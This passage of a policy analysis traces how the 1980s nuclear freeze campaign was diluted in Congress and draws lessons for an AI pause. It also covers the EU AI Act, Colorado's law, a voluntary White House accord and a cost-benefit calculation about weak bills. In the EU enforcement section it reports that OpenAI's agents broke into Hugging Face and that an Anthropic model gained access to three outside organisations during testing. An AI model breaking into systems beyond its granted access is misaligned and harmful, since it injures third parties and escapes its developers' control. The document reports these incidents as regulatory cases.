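The White House was also thinking about public opinion. Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, found internal memos from 1982 on how to counter the movement. James Cicconi, an assistant to the chief of staff, argued that unless the administration adopted "freeze language", it would "not succeed in co-opting any significant part of the freeze movement". Another adviser, Red Cavaney, thought it would be extremely difficult to neutralise the movement completely and advised against deriding people who supported a freeze for moral reasons. A second freeze resolution allowed legislators to oppose Forsberg's proposal and still tell voters that they had supported a freeze.

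### The votes of 1982

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a freeze-first resolution by 28 votes to 8 in June. On 5 August, after heavy White House lobbying, its opponents won a House vote, 204 to 202, to replace the text with one that put sharp reductions first. If one member of the majority had switched sides, the vote would have tied and the replacement would have failed.

The House then passed the amended resolution by 273 to 125. The freeze had lost that day, but the resolution was still called House Joint Resolution 521, as it had been when the committee sent out its freeze-first text. Anyone who followed only the number and the final vote would have concluded that the freeze had won by more than two to one.

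The campaign did much better with voters. In November 1982, freeze measures were on the ballot in 28 states and localities and passed in 25, by Lowenthal and Freedman's count. Wittner, who includes more local votes and Wisconsin's September vote, counts victories in nine of the ten states that voted and in all but three localities. In California, Reagan's home state, the measure passed by 52% to 48%.

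The proposals in these votes varied. California's measure told the governor to write to the President and other federal officials urging a freeze. Michigan's also asked Congress to move the money saved to civilian uses, and New Jersey's mentioned tax cuts. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) argued that many people had used a yes-or-no question to express a general hope for less nuclear danger. Heritage opposed the freeze, but a Newsweek poll from March 1982 fits its interpretation. The poll found 60% support for a freeze, although 43% of those surveyed had not heard of the campaign.

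### What the House passed in May 1983

Freeze supporters believed the midterm elections had gained them 20 to 30 seats in the House, and they tried again in 1983 with House Joint Resolution 13. Opponents expected to lose the final vote, so they set out to delay it and to complicate a simple proposal with amendments. The House debated the resolution for 42 hours, on six days spread over nearly two months.

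Much of the debate concerned whether the resolution would bind the President. Mackay's *The nuclear freeze resolution* recounts that the sponsors struggled to give a consistent answer, and that the Republican leader, Bob Michel, compared their text to "50 pounds of jello". Some of the proposed amendments would have left the resolution with no effect. One would have let Reagan choose between negotiating the freeze and negotiating his own reductions, and the House rejected it by only 215 to 209, according to a March newspaper story, *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea*. The delay also gave the President time to announce the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shield the country from missiles, while the House was still debating.

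The opponents' most important success was an amendment from Elliott Levitas, a Georgia Democrat, which passed by 221 to 203. It called for reductions to follow the freeze "within a reasonable specified period of time as determined by negotiators". Supporters and opponents agreed that the freeze would end if the reductions didn't arrive in time, as NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported. The House passed the resolution on 4 May by 278 to 149.

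The table compares the passed text with the Kennedy–Hatfield resolution, using the National Academies' account and the summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*. The sponsors had already revised their own text between 1982 and 1983, so not every difference came from opponents.

| | Kennedy–Hatfield, March 1982 | House text, May 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| The freeze | The two countries should "decide when and how" to achieve it | Their talks should pursue "the objective of negotiating" an immediate freeze, and decide when and how |
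| What stops | Testing, production and further deployment of warheads, missiles and other delivery systems | The same, plus air defences against nuclear bombers and systems that threaten missile submarines |
| Reductions | After the freeze, with no deadline | After the freeze, within a period that negotiators set; otherwise the freeze ends |
| New US weapons before an agreement | No provision | Modernisation and deployment may continue, including NATO's planned missiles in Europe |
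| Replacing old weapons | No provision | One for one, with the same type |
| Other approaches | No provision | Committees to study a "build-down", in which new weapons replace a larger number of old ones |

Some of these changes did not harm the freeze. One-for-one replacement was part of Forsberg's own plan. Adding air defences broadened the freeze and answered critics who said Soviet defences would keep improving while American bombers aged. It would also have made an agreement harder to verify and negotiate.

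The provision on new American weapons changed less than it seems to, because a non-binding request for a mutual freeze could not have stopped any weapon before the Soviet Union agreed to the freeze. The provision was more useful politically, because a member could vote for the freeze one week and for the MX another without contradicting the text.

The Levitas amendment weakened the freeze by making it easier to end. Suppose negotiators allowed three years for reductions. Under the Kennedy–Hatfield text, a government that refused to reduce would still have to observe the freeze. Under the House text, it could stall for three years and then build whatever it liked. The deadline did give a government that valued the freeze a reason to agree to reductions, which critics had complained the original proposal did not require. But Reagan's administration plainly preferred new weapons to a freeze,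 so for the United States the deadline would have been mainly a way to end the freeze.

Both sides then claimed victory. The sponsors pointed out that the freeze still came before the reductions, the point they had lost in August 1982. Michel declared that "the pure 'freeze' has lost". Both statements were accurate, because the sponsors were describing when the freeze would start and Michel how it could end.

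The next day, President Reagan welcomed the Levitas amendment and called the resolution "greatly improved", but he still refused to support it (Reagan Library, 1983). The sponsors may not have needed to accept the amendment to get a majority. NZPA-Reuter described House approval as certain before the amendment, and said that opponents agreed to a final vote soon after winning it. If that is right, the sponsors accepted the most damaging change in the text in return for an end to the delay.

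At least 64 of the 221 members who voted for the Levitas amendment must have gone on to vote for the resolution, because only 149 members voted against it and at most eight others missed the vote. The roll calls do not show how many of them would have supported the resolution without the amendment.

### The Senate, and the demand to cut off funds

On 31 October 1983 Kennedy offered the freeze in the Republican-controlled Senate as an amendment to a bill on the national debt. Senators voted 58 to 40 to table it, which kills a proposal without a direct vote on its merits. Kennedy's side had expected to lose and wanted every senator on record before the election year.

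Senators who had voted against the freeze then got a chance to support the build-down. The Senate voted 84 to 13 not to table it, but only on the condition that its sponsors would withdraw it. This let most senators show an interest in arms control by supporting a measure everyone knew would go no further.

In December the campaign's national conference decided that resolutions were no longer enough. The campaign would ask Congress to suspend funding for testing nuclear warheads, and for testing and deploying new ballistic missiles and anti-satellite weapons, as long as the Soviet Union stopped the same activities. The proposal covered less than Forsberg's freeze, because it allowed production to continue, but it would have had legal force.

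The new demand split the campaign's supporters in Congress. In 1983 members could vote for both the freeze and the MX missile, and some did. Maar notes that Congress authorised money for the missile soon after the House passed the freeze resolution, and concludes that its commitment to the freeze was "more rhetorical than meaningful". Under the 1984 proposal these members had to choose between the two, and the National Academies report that the number of supporters fell. By spring the freeze was only one of several arms control proposals before Congress.

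The symbolic version kept its support in the Senate. Voteview's *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 654* shows that senators tabled another Kennedy freeze amendment by 55 to 42 in October 1984, which gave the freeze two more votes than a year earlier. The National Academies don't say how many members the funding demand lost, and the cause had also suffered after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983. Still, the contrast between the two versions suggests that many of the 278 votes in the House were for a freeze that had no practical consequences.

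Congress could refuse money for a weapon. Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 751* records that in December 1982, five months before passing the freeze resolution, the House voted 245 to 176 to delete all $988 million for the MX from a spending bill. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credited the movement with this rebellion, though they noted that Congress in the end only held up the money. Senators had also objected since March that the administration hadn't decided where to put the missiles, so a binding limit on the MX could attract members who would never have voted to stop all new missiles.

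The Democratic Party put the freeze in its 1984 platform, and Reagan won re-election easily. The campaign merged with another peace organisation in 1987.

### Did the campaign change Reagan's policy?

Reagan began his presidency with a large nuclear build-up, but before leaving office he signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much the freeze campaign contributed to this change.

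Wittner gives the movement a great deal of credit, based on what officials said later and on the timing of Reagan's words. Robert McFarlane, who became Reagan's national security adviser, told him that the White House saw the movement as a threat to funding for new weapons and possibly to re-election. In April 1982, weeks after the Kennedy–Hatfield resolution, Reagan began saying publicly that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Maar reaches a similar conclusion from the White House files. Cavaney's memo about countering the movement is dated 16 April, the day before Reagan first used that sentence in a radio address.

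The memos are good evidence that officials were worried but weaker evidence that policy changed, because most of them are about winning an argument. Cicconi, for example, recommended that the administration use the language of a freeze so that it could avoid an actual one.

Other historians emphasize Reagan's own beliefs. Paul Lettow's *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) and Martin and Annelise Anderson's *Reagan's Secret War* (2009) use his earlier statements and declassified records of his meetings to argue that he had long wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons. On this view, he didn't need a protest movement to persuade him. Maar objects that this neglects domestic politics and exaggerates Reagan's part in making nuclear policy. Long-held beliefs also can't explain why his public language changed when it did.

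A remark attributed to Reagan supports both sides. According to his secretary of state, George Shultz, Reagan said in the autumn of 1983 that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue", he might go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Wittner quotes this as a response to pressure, and the first half of the remark supports that reading. But a politician who only wanted to quiet the protests could have offered something much smaller.

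A third explanation is that the Soviet Union deserves most of the credit, above all Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985. Raymond Garthoff's *The Great Transition* (1994) is a well-known example. Reagan signed no arms treaty with the three Soviet leaders before Gorbachev. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles became possible after Gorbachev stopped insisting that it wait for limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative. By then the freeze campaign had lost most of its momentum. However, Beth Fischer's *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) dates Reagan's shift to a more conciliatory policy to January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took office, so Soviet change can't account for all of the shift.

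Wittner replies that the movement influenced Gorbachev too. He cites Gorbachev's 1988 statement to a Western newspaper that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of physicians, scientists, ecologists and antiwar organisations. That is a politician's public remark, and it covers many groups besides the freeze campaign.

The evidence for the campaign's influence is strongest for 1982. That spring, Time reported that the administration, reacting to antinuclear feeling, was preparing for talks earlier than some diplomatic experts wanted. The talks opened in June, so supporters who had backed the freeze to restart negotiations got much of what they wanted within months. The argument that the campaign helped bring about the later treaties is much weaker, because it depends on claims about either Reagan's private motives or Gorbachev's.

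The campaign may also have helped bring about the Strategic Defense Initiative, which it opposed. The physicist Edward Teller wrote to Reagan in July 1982 that missile defence would be "a uniquely effective reply" to advocates of a freeze. At least one promoter of missile defence therefore presented it partly as an answer to the movement, but Reagan had his own reasons for wanting it, so the letter doesn't show that the movement caused the initiative.

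Wittner says that the campaign had secured its objectives by the early 1990s, when both countries had stopped testing and deploying new weapons and had cut their arsenals. This is too generous when measured against Forsberg's stated purpose, which was to stop a particular generation of weapons. The United States built those weapons: the Pershing II reached Europe in late 1983 and the MX entered service in 1986. The two countries built first, then agreed to reduce, and stopped testing last, which is closer to Jackson and Warner's sequence than to Forsberg's. That order doesn't show that the build-up produced the reductions, but the freeze she proposed did not happen.

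### How far the case carries over

The lesson about sequence applies to almost any pause, because it depends on a proposal's wording rather than on anything specific to missiles. An AI bill amended to wait for a treaty with China, or for an agency's standards, would still call for a pause, probably under the same title. A negotiator can test such an amendment by asking what a developer could no longer do on the day after enactment. If the answer is "nothing", the amendment has postponed the pause, as Jackson and Warner's wording postponed the freeze.

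Deadlines need similar care. A clause that ends a pause if no treaty is reached within two years rewards any government or company that wants the talks to fail, even if the clause is meant to encourage diplomacy.

The freeze vote counts are a less useful guide to support for an AI pause. The freeze resolutions asked for negotiations and bound nobody, while the Sanders–Casar bill of September 2026 would restrain American developers from the start and punish violators. Campaigners can learn about as much from a legislator's signature on a statement in favour of pausing AI as they could from a vote for the freeze in 1983. They would learn more from a vote on money, or on a limit that affects a company in the legislator's own state.

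The arguments about rivals also differ. Reagan objected even to a mutual freeze, but a mutual AI pause would address the objection about China if each country could check that the other was complying.

An AI pause would also differ from the nuclear freeze in what it covers and whom it restrains. Forsberg's plan would have left the missiles much as they were, with spare parts and replacements of the same type. AI models might become more capable even if training stopped, because developers could still find better ways to use existing ones. Two governments owned all the weapons the freeze would have covered, whereas private companies in several countries are developing frontier models. To keep the danger from growing, an AI pause would therefore need to restrain more parties and do more than stop the production of new models.

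## Following a law after the vote: delay, delegated detail and voluntary substitutes

The nuclear freeze never became law, so no official had to carry it out. If a pause on frontier AI became law, other people would write its detailed rules, decide when they started and choose whether to punish anyone for breaking them. The European Union's AI Act is the best case for studying this stage, because EU institutions have negotiated, enacted, amended and begun to enforce it in under six years. The Act places duties on the developers of frontier models and lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, have a model taken off the market, though it doesn't pause anything.

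### How frontier models got into the AI Act

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 treated AI as a product safety issue. It sorted AI systems by what people used them for, banned a few uses, and set strict rules for "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that a general-purpose model has no particular use to classify. The draft would have placed duties on the maker of a recruitment tool but almost none on the company that trained the model inside it.

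National governments, which negotiate through the Council, addressed the gap in late 2021 with a new article that worked more like an exemption. Offering a general-purpose system would not by itself have brought its provider under the Act, and the duties would have fallen on whoever put the system to a high-risk use. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, welcomed the news that regulating general AI was "on the table". In late 2022 the governments wanted rules for such systems but left the Commission to adapt the requirements afterwards.

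Parliament went much further in June 2023, a few months after ChatGPT became popular. Its text covered "foundation models" of any size. Developers would have had to show, throughout development, that they had identified and mitigated risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, according to Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023). They would also have had to design the model for "adequate" predictability, interpretability and corrigibility. Nobody could fully explain how a large model reached its answers, so a regulator might have blocked such models or approved them all, depending on how strictly it read "adequate".

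Companies and governments then pushed back. Microsoft (2023) asked the negotiators to keep Parliament's concept of a foundation model but define it more narrowly, and to make the requirements "feasible". Euractiv (2023) reported that in November France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct that would initially carry no sanctions. The codes would have bound only the companies that signed them, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. Two European developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, had pressed for lighter rules.

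The three governments could make this demand because they needed only one ally to block the law. A blocking minority in the Council needs at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population, and these three represented about 47%. Gstrein and colleagues name Spain as another government that challenged Parliament's approach.

Spain also chaired the Council at the time. On 28 November it circulated a compromise that it described as containing "only very limited obligations" (the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023)). The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, after a session of about 36 hours, and Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. The table lists the duties in each of these versions. Its last column draws on the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations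 under the AI Act* and INNOQ's *General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Models*. CMS's *AI Act* lists Parliament's administrative duties.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Compromise, November 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with risk duties | All foundation models | Measured by training above 10^26 operations and by 10,000 business users, or chosen by the AI Office | Presumed above 10^25 operations; the Commission can add others |
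| Managing risk | Identify and mitigate risks throughout development; meet design standards | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | The same, with adversarial testing |
| Serious incidents | No specific duty | Report to the Commission | Report to the Commission |
| Administration | Quality management system; entry in an EU database; ten years of records | Technical documentation | Technical documentation |
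| Showing compliance | Evidence for each duty | An approved code of practice, or another adequate method | A code of practice, or another adequate method |

The final Act is weaker than Parliament's text because it places the risk duties on far fewer models and drops the design standards, although it is stronger on incidents. It is much stronger than what France, Germany and Italy had asked for, because its duties bind every company that meets the definition and the Commission can fine those that break them.

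In the last week of talks, negotiators lowered the threshold by a factor of ten, to 10^25 operations. GPT-4, at an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations, is above the final threshold but would have been below the November one. A fixed threshold also covers more models each year as developers train larger ones, although more efficient training tends to reduce the number covered.

The November compromise excluded "research, development, and prototyping activities preceding the release on the market" from its definition of a general-purpose model. The final Act kept a similar exception. For someone who wants a pause on training, this exception may matter more than anything in the table, because training and internal testing happen before release. Developers must still notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. But the exception left a question that the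 Commission would have to address in 2026.

### Filling in the details

The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. Independent experts chosen by the Commission wrote a code of practice to answer such questions, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, but most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

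In some places the code demands more than the Act's text suggests. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", while the code gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. The code covers such breaches even if nobody was hurt, whereas California's law requires developers to report stolen model weights only if someone was. The code also calls for outside evaluators to test models, with exceptions that include developers who can't find a qualified evaluator.

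The code is weaker on the central question of what level of systemic risk is acceptable. Each company sets its own criteria and then has to follow them, though a regulator can object to the criteria.

The Commission also issued guidelines that month. One of them, which no legislator voted on, defines when a company that further trains another developer's model becomes responsible for the result as a new model. Normally this happens only if the company uses more than a third of the operations used to train the original. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, the limit is 2 × 10^25. The company could therefore use 1.5 × 10^25 without taking on a developer's duties, although that amount would put a model built from scratch above the Act's threshold. The guideline has the sensible purpose of sparing thousands of small firms that adjust existing models, but it also gives a large firm a way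 to plan around the rules.

The Act left the question open, so this isn't necessarily bureaucratic drift, in which an agency departs from what lawmakers wanted. The test is whether the excluded cases are among those that worried lawmakers, judging by the Act's stated purpose.

### The simplification package

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament voted for its own version in March 2026 and replaced it in June with a text it had agreed with the Council (the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)). The result, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start.

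It postponed those rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for high-risk uses such as hiring, and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products. In the regulation, legislators justified the delays on the grounds that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would check compliance.

If the rules had started on time without standards, companies could fairly have complained that they didn't know what to do. But a start date that moves whenever preparations run late gives opponents a reason to slow the preparations. The Commission's proposal would have created that incentive. It tied the start to the readiness of standards, with December 2027 as the latest date for high-risk uses, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Parliament and the Council removed the condition and made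 the latest date the fixed start date. They gave up the chance of an earlier start, but another delay now requires another law.

The package also softened a duty to ensure that staff understand AI into a duty to take measures that support their understanding. It removed the Commission's power to approve codes of practice by a formal legal act, which under the original Act would have given a code "general validity" in the EU. The Commission had never used this power, so it remains unclear exactly what general validity would have meant for companies that refused to sign.

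Other parts of the package strengthened the Act. The package banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sole authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own model (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). A large developer is therefore less likely to face a strict regulator in one country and a passive one in another.

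The postponement changed very little for frontier models. According to Lawfare, it did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. It did delay the rules for recruitment software, but a headline saying that Europe had delayed its AI Act would mislead readers about the companies that a pause would target.

### The first months of enforcement

Developers' duties have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not punish a breach. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require measures to reduce risk, and fine a company up to 3% of its global annual turnover. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

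The official page listing these powers says that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", because private discussions with developers remain the AI Office's preferred tool. This may be sensible, since a regulator can often get a problem fixed faster by asking. But because the discussions are private, outsiders can't tell which ones succeed.

The AI Office's new enforcement powers were tested at once, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe's response "has been silence", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and in October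 used its new power to demand more, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies and was also preparing formal investigations, which might open that month or in January (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Four months without a fine is weak evidence that the law has failed, because EU cases against large companies often take years. It is more worrying that the Act may not cover the two incidents. Both happened during testing, and some lawyers argue that the exception for research therefore applies. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can act on what a model does to customers, but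 may be unable to act on what it does to third parties while its developer is still testing it. Legislators could fix this by adding one sentence to the Act, and would need to do so before using it as the basis for any limit on training.

The AI Office could also run short of money. Lawfare cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The 2026 regulation says the Commission "should" give the office adequate resources, but only in its introductory recitals, which help courts interpret a law and don't commit anyone to spending money.

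### Colorado's AI law

The EU postponed part of a law while the rest took effect. Colorado postponed its whole law, and the original duties never applied to anyone.

In May 2024, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205, which dealt with AI discrimination rather than frontier risk. Companies that built or used AI for important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans and housing, would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies using these systems would also have had to assess their effects. Polis published his reservations when he signed the bill and urged legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, so companies knew from the start that he didn't regard the text as final.

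Legislators tried and failed to revise the law in the spring of 2025. Talks at a special session in August also failed, so they cut the bill down to one change, moving the law's start date to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, before the law had started, they replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, which starts in January 2027. The new law dropped the general duty of care and the required assessments. It relies mainly on telling people when an automated system has influenced a decision, explaining unfavourable outcomes and offering human review.

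As in California, a duty to prevent harm became mostly a duty to disclose. The replacement still helps job applicants, who can use an explanation to challenge a mistake, and it gives companies clearer instructions than "reasonable care" did. But this law no longer requires a company to check whether its system is rejecting qualified older applicants, and the applicants will struggle to detect the pattern themselves because each sees only one decision.

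The delays probably helped the law's opponents. If the duties had applied for even a year, legislators could have examined actual assessments and costs, but in 2026 they were still debating predictions. Some companies would also have already paid to comply, and might have resented a repeal that spared their competitors the expense. Defenders of the delay can say that Colorado avoided imposing a law its own governor thought unworkable. Both points may be true, but a sponsor who accepts a late start date should expect opponents to use the interval to reopen the bargain.

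A pause would be even more vulnerable to this. If it began two years after enactment, developers could train their largest planned models in the meantime, then argue that the danger had either already arrived or had never been real.

### Promises in place of a law

Companies can also act before there is a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, explains how this can prevent one, using the case of pollution. Citizens who want a statute have to spend time and money organising for it. If companies voluntarily clean up enough, the remaining benefit of a statute is no longer worth that effort, so the citizens don't organise.

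Suppose a statute would be worth 100 to its supporters, and a campaign certain to win it would take effort they value at 30. Campaigning would leave them 70 better off. If companies offer measures worth 70 without a law, the supporters gain nothing more by campaigning, so the measures can be worth 30 less than the statute. If the campaign would take effort valued at 60, an offer worth 40 is enough. Companies can therefore satisfy scattered, busy people with weaker measures than a well-organised group would accept. Promises that work this way keep a campaign for the bill from forming, which is separate from their effect on a pivotal legislator, who will accept less regulation once the status quo has improved.

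Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals in American states. Companies cut their releases more in states where higher membership of conservation groups indicated a greater threat of regulation. Maxwell and colleagues also showed that, under certain conditions, voluntary action can leave everyone better off, because the public gets most of what it wanted and both sides avoid the expense of a political fight.

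That conclusion depends on the companies keeping their word. If the promise worth 70 in the example has only an even chance of being kept, its expected value is 35, and the supporters should keep campaigning. American factories had to report their toxic releases to a public register, so citizens could check on them. There is no comparable register of how carefully a laboratory tests its models.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI in general. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project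 optimism and police yourselves."

The Accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed some with the administration in early December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
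| End of December 2026 | Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt internal minimum standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check whether it is complying |

Dates make the promises easier to check, but a company can complete most of these items with a signature or an announcement. A company that signs a contract with an auditor on 31 December has met the deadline even if the auditor doesn't start until the autumn, and there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The standards are internal, so six companies could adopt six different minimums. The deadlines also don't restrict what a company may train or release.

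The timing fits the theory, since the companies signed six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill and during a short revival of bipartisan interest in AI safety. It doesn't prove that the companies meant to prevent a statute. A strict federal law was already unlikely with Trump in office and Johnson controlling the House calendar. The companies may have been thinking of the next Congress, the states or their customers, or may have wanted to please the President.

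The reply to Maxwell and colleagues is that a promise can also make a law easier to write and pass. It shows that a measure is practical, gives drafters wording to copy, and makes it awkward for a company to claim later that the same duty is impossible. Companies that keep a promise may also want the law to bind competitors that don't. California's SB 53, for example, made large developers publish safety frameworks after several had already begun to do so voluntarily. The White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

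A law based on a voluntary promise tends to keep the promise's terms, including what they leave open. SB 53 still lets each company decide what its framework contains, and a statute that copied the Accord would require an auditor without saying what the auditor must be allowed to see. Such a template is of little use to a supporter of a pause because it does not limit training. Someone who wants outside scrutiny has more reason to welcome the Accord, and could draft a bill that takes its five items and adds the common standard, audit deadline, publication of results and penalty that they lack.

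The events in Europe suggest how much legal backing matters. OpenAI and Anthropic chose which documents to give the AI Office, and when these weren't enough, the office had the right to demand the rest. The Accord's voluntary terms don't give American officials that right.

### Signs that a law is losing its purpose

Someone tracking a law after enactment needs to write down its dates, budget and expected first actions on the day it passes, while its stated purpose is still fresh. After that, they should watch for four developments.

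- An agency misses a deadline on which somebody else's duty depends. A late annual report may not matter much, but a late standard can delay the law itself, as it did for the EU's high-risk rules.
- The responsible office has duties but too few people. The number of qualified staff for each company supervised is more informative than the total budget, and a sentence saying that resources "should" be adequate doesn't count as funding.
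- Nobody uses the enforcement powers after a serious and public incident. A lack of fines could mean that companies are complying, so it is better to look for earlier steps, such as demands for information, inspections and orders to fix a problem.
- Official guidance covers fewer companies or events than the text does. California's emergency services office took a narrow view when it found that the attack on Hugging Face didn't have to be reported. The thing to compare is each defined term in the guidance with the same term in the law, and then with the harm the authors said they wanted to prevent.

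## Deciding whether to accept a weakened version

Supporters of a pause may have to choose between a weak bill that can pass now and a strong one that can't pass yet. They must decide before anyone knows how an agency will enforce the weak law or whether a stronger one will follow. Putting rough numbers on their guesses about these outcomes shows which guesses the decision depends on.

### The accept-or-refuse calculation

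Suppose supporters value the full measure at 100, the weak bill at 15, and no law at 0. They put the chance of getting the full measure later at 10% if they refuse the weak bill and 5% if they accept it, because legislators who have just passed one AI law may not want to return to the subject.

If they accept, they get 15 for certain and a 5% chance of the remaining 85:

15 + 0.05 × 85 = 19.25

If they refuse, they get a 10% chance of 100, an expected value of 10. Accepting is better, even though it halves their chance of the full measure.

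Now suppose the weak law does harm, perhaps because it overrides better state laws, and is worth −5. Accepting is then worth −5 + 0.05 × 105 = 0.25. Refusing is still worth 10, so they should refuse. With these chances, the weak law has to be worth a little over 5 to justify accepting it.

Even the harmful law would be worth accepting if doing so raised the chance of the full measure to 20%, because the expected value of accepting would then be −5 + 0.20 × 105 = 16. The choice therefore depends mostly on whether the weak version helps at all and whether accepting it makes the full measure more or less likely.

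The example leaves out the possibility that refusing brings a better compromise. If refusing also carried a 40% chance of a bill worth 30, it would be worth 10 + 12 = 22, and supporters should hold out. Within four days of its draft bill leaking in October 2026, for example, Anthropic had promised to rewrite the wording on preemption (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). But an offer can get worse or disappear. California's SB 53 was weaker than the bill Newsom had vetoed, and the Senate talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

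The full measure may also lose value while its supporters wait. A pause that begins after someone has trained a dangerous model might be worth 40 instead of 100. In the first example, refusing would then be worth 4 and accepting 16.25. People who expect the danger soon therefore have more reason to accept a weak law that does some good, although they may be the least inclined to compromise.

### Karnofsky on partial pauses

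Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2023 that if it were up to him, the world would pause immediately. He meant a global halt, backed by regulation, covering larger models, the chips used to train them and better training methods. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

He feared that a campaign for such a pause would produce a "partial pause" instead. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to countries that had not. A government might ban large training runs but let companies keep improving their existing models, methods and hardware, so that progress jumped when the ban ended. Rules with enough loopholes might bind only the developers who chose to respect them, leaving AI development to less careful people.

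Karnofsky then judged two specific cases:

| | Probably good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Act of Congress | Executive orders |
| What stops | Training runs larger than the largest so far | Scaling up models |
| Expected end | When science can convincingly limit the risks | When the other party wins the presidency |
| Public support | Broad | Not specified |
| Enforcement | Could be weak at first | Patchy |
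| Limits on chips and better methods | None needed | None |

Karnofsky had little confidence in either judgement. The two pauses have much the same technical gaps and differ mainly in how durable they are. He hoped the statute would show other countries that the United States took the danger seriously, and so lead to better enforcement and wider agreement. He therefore valued the weak version largely because it might improve the chance of getting a stronger one. He also worried that a poor pause might lead people to conclude that its advocates had "cried wolf", which would lower that chance.

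Karnofsky preferred to start with conditional commitments. A company would promise that if a model showed a certain dangerous ability, the company would go no further until certain safeguards were in place. People who doubt that models will become so dangerous can agree to this because they expect the condition never to apply. Karnofsky thought governments should eventually impose stricter rules than the companies' own, but he disliked fighting an improvement just because people might mistake it for a sufficient one.

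The best argument for accepting any improvement is that the benefit is real now, while the harm from false reassurance is speculative. In the calculation, this argument holds as long as accepting the weakened version doesn't greatly reduce the chance of passing the full measure.

### What happened to the conditional commitments

Anthropic had adopted a policy of this kind in 2023. Karnofsky joined the company full-time in January 2025 and spent about a year pushing to change the policy. On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) announced a new version that dropped the implied commitment to pause alone if safeguards fell behind. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical review by Mowshowitz, describes the new version as abandoning many previous commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

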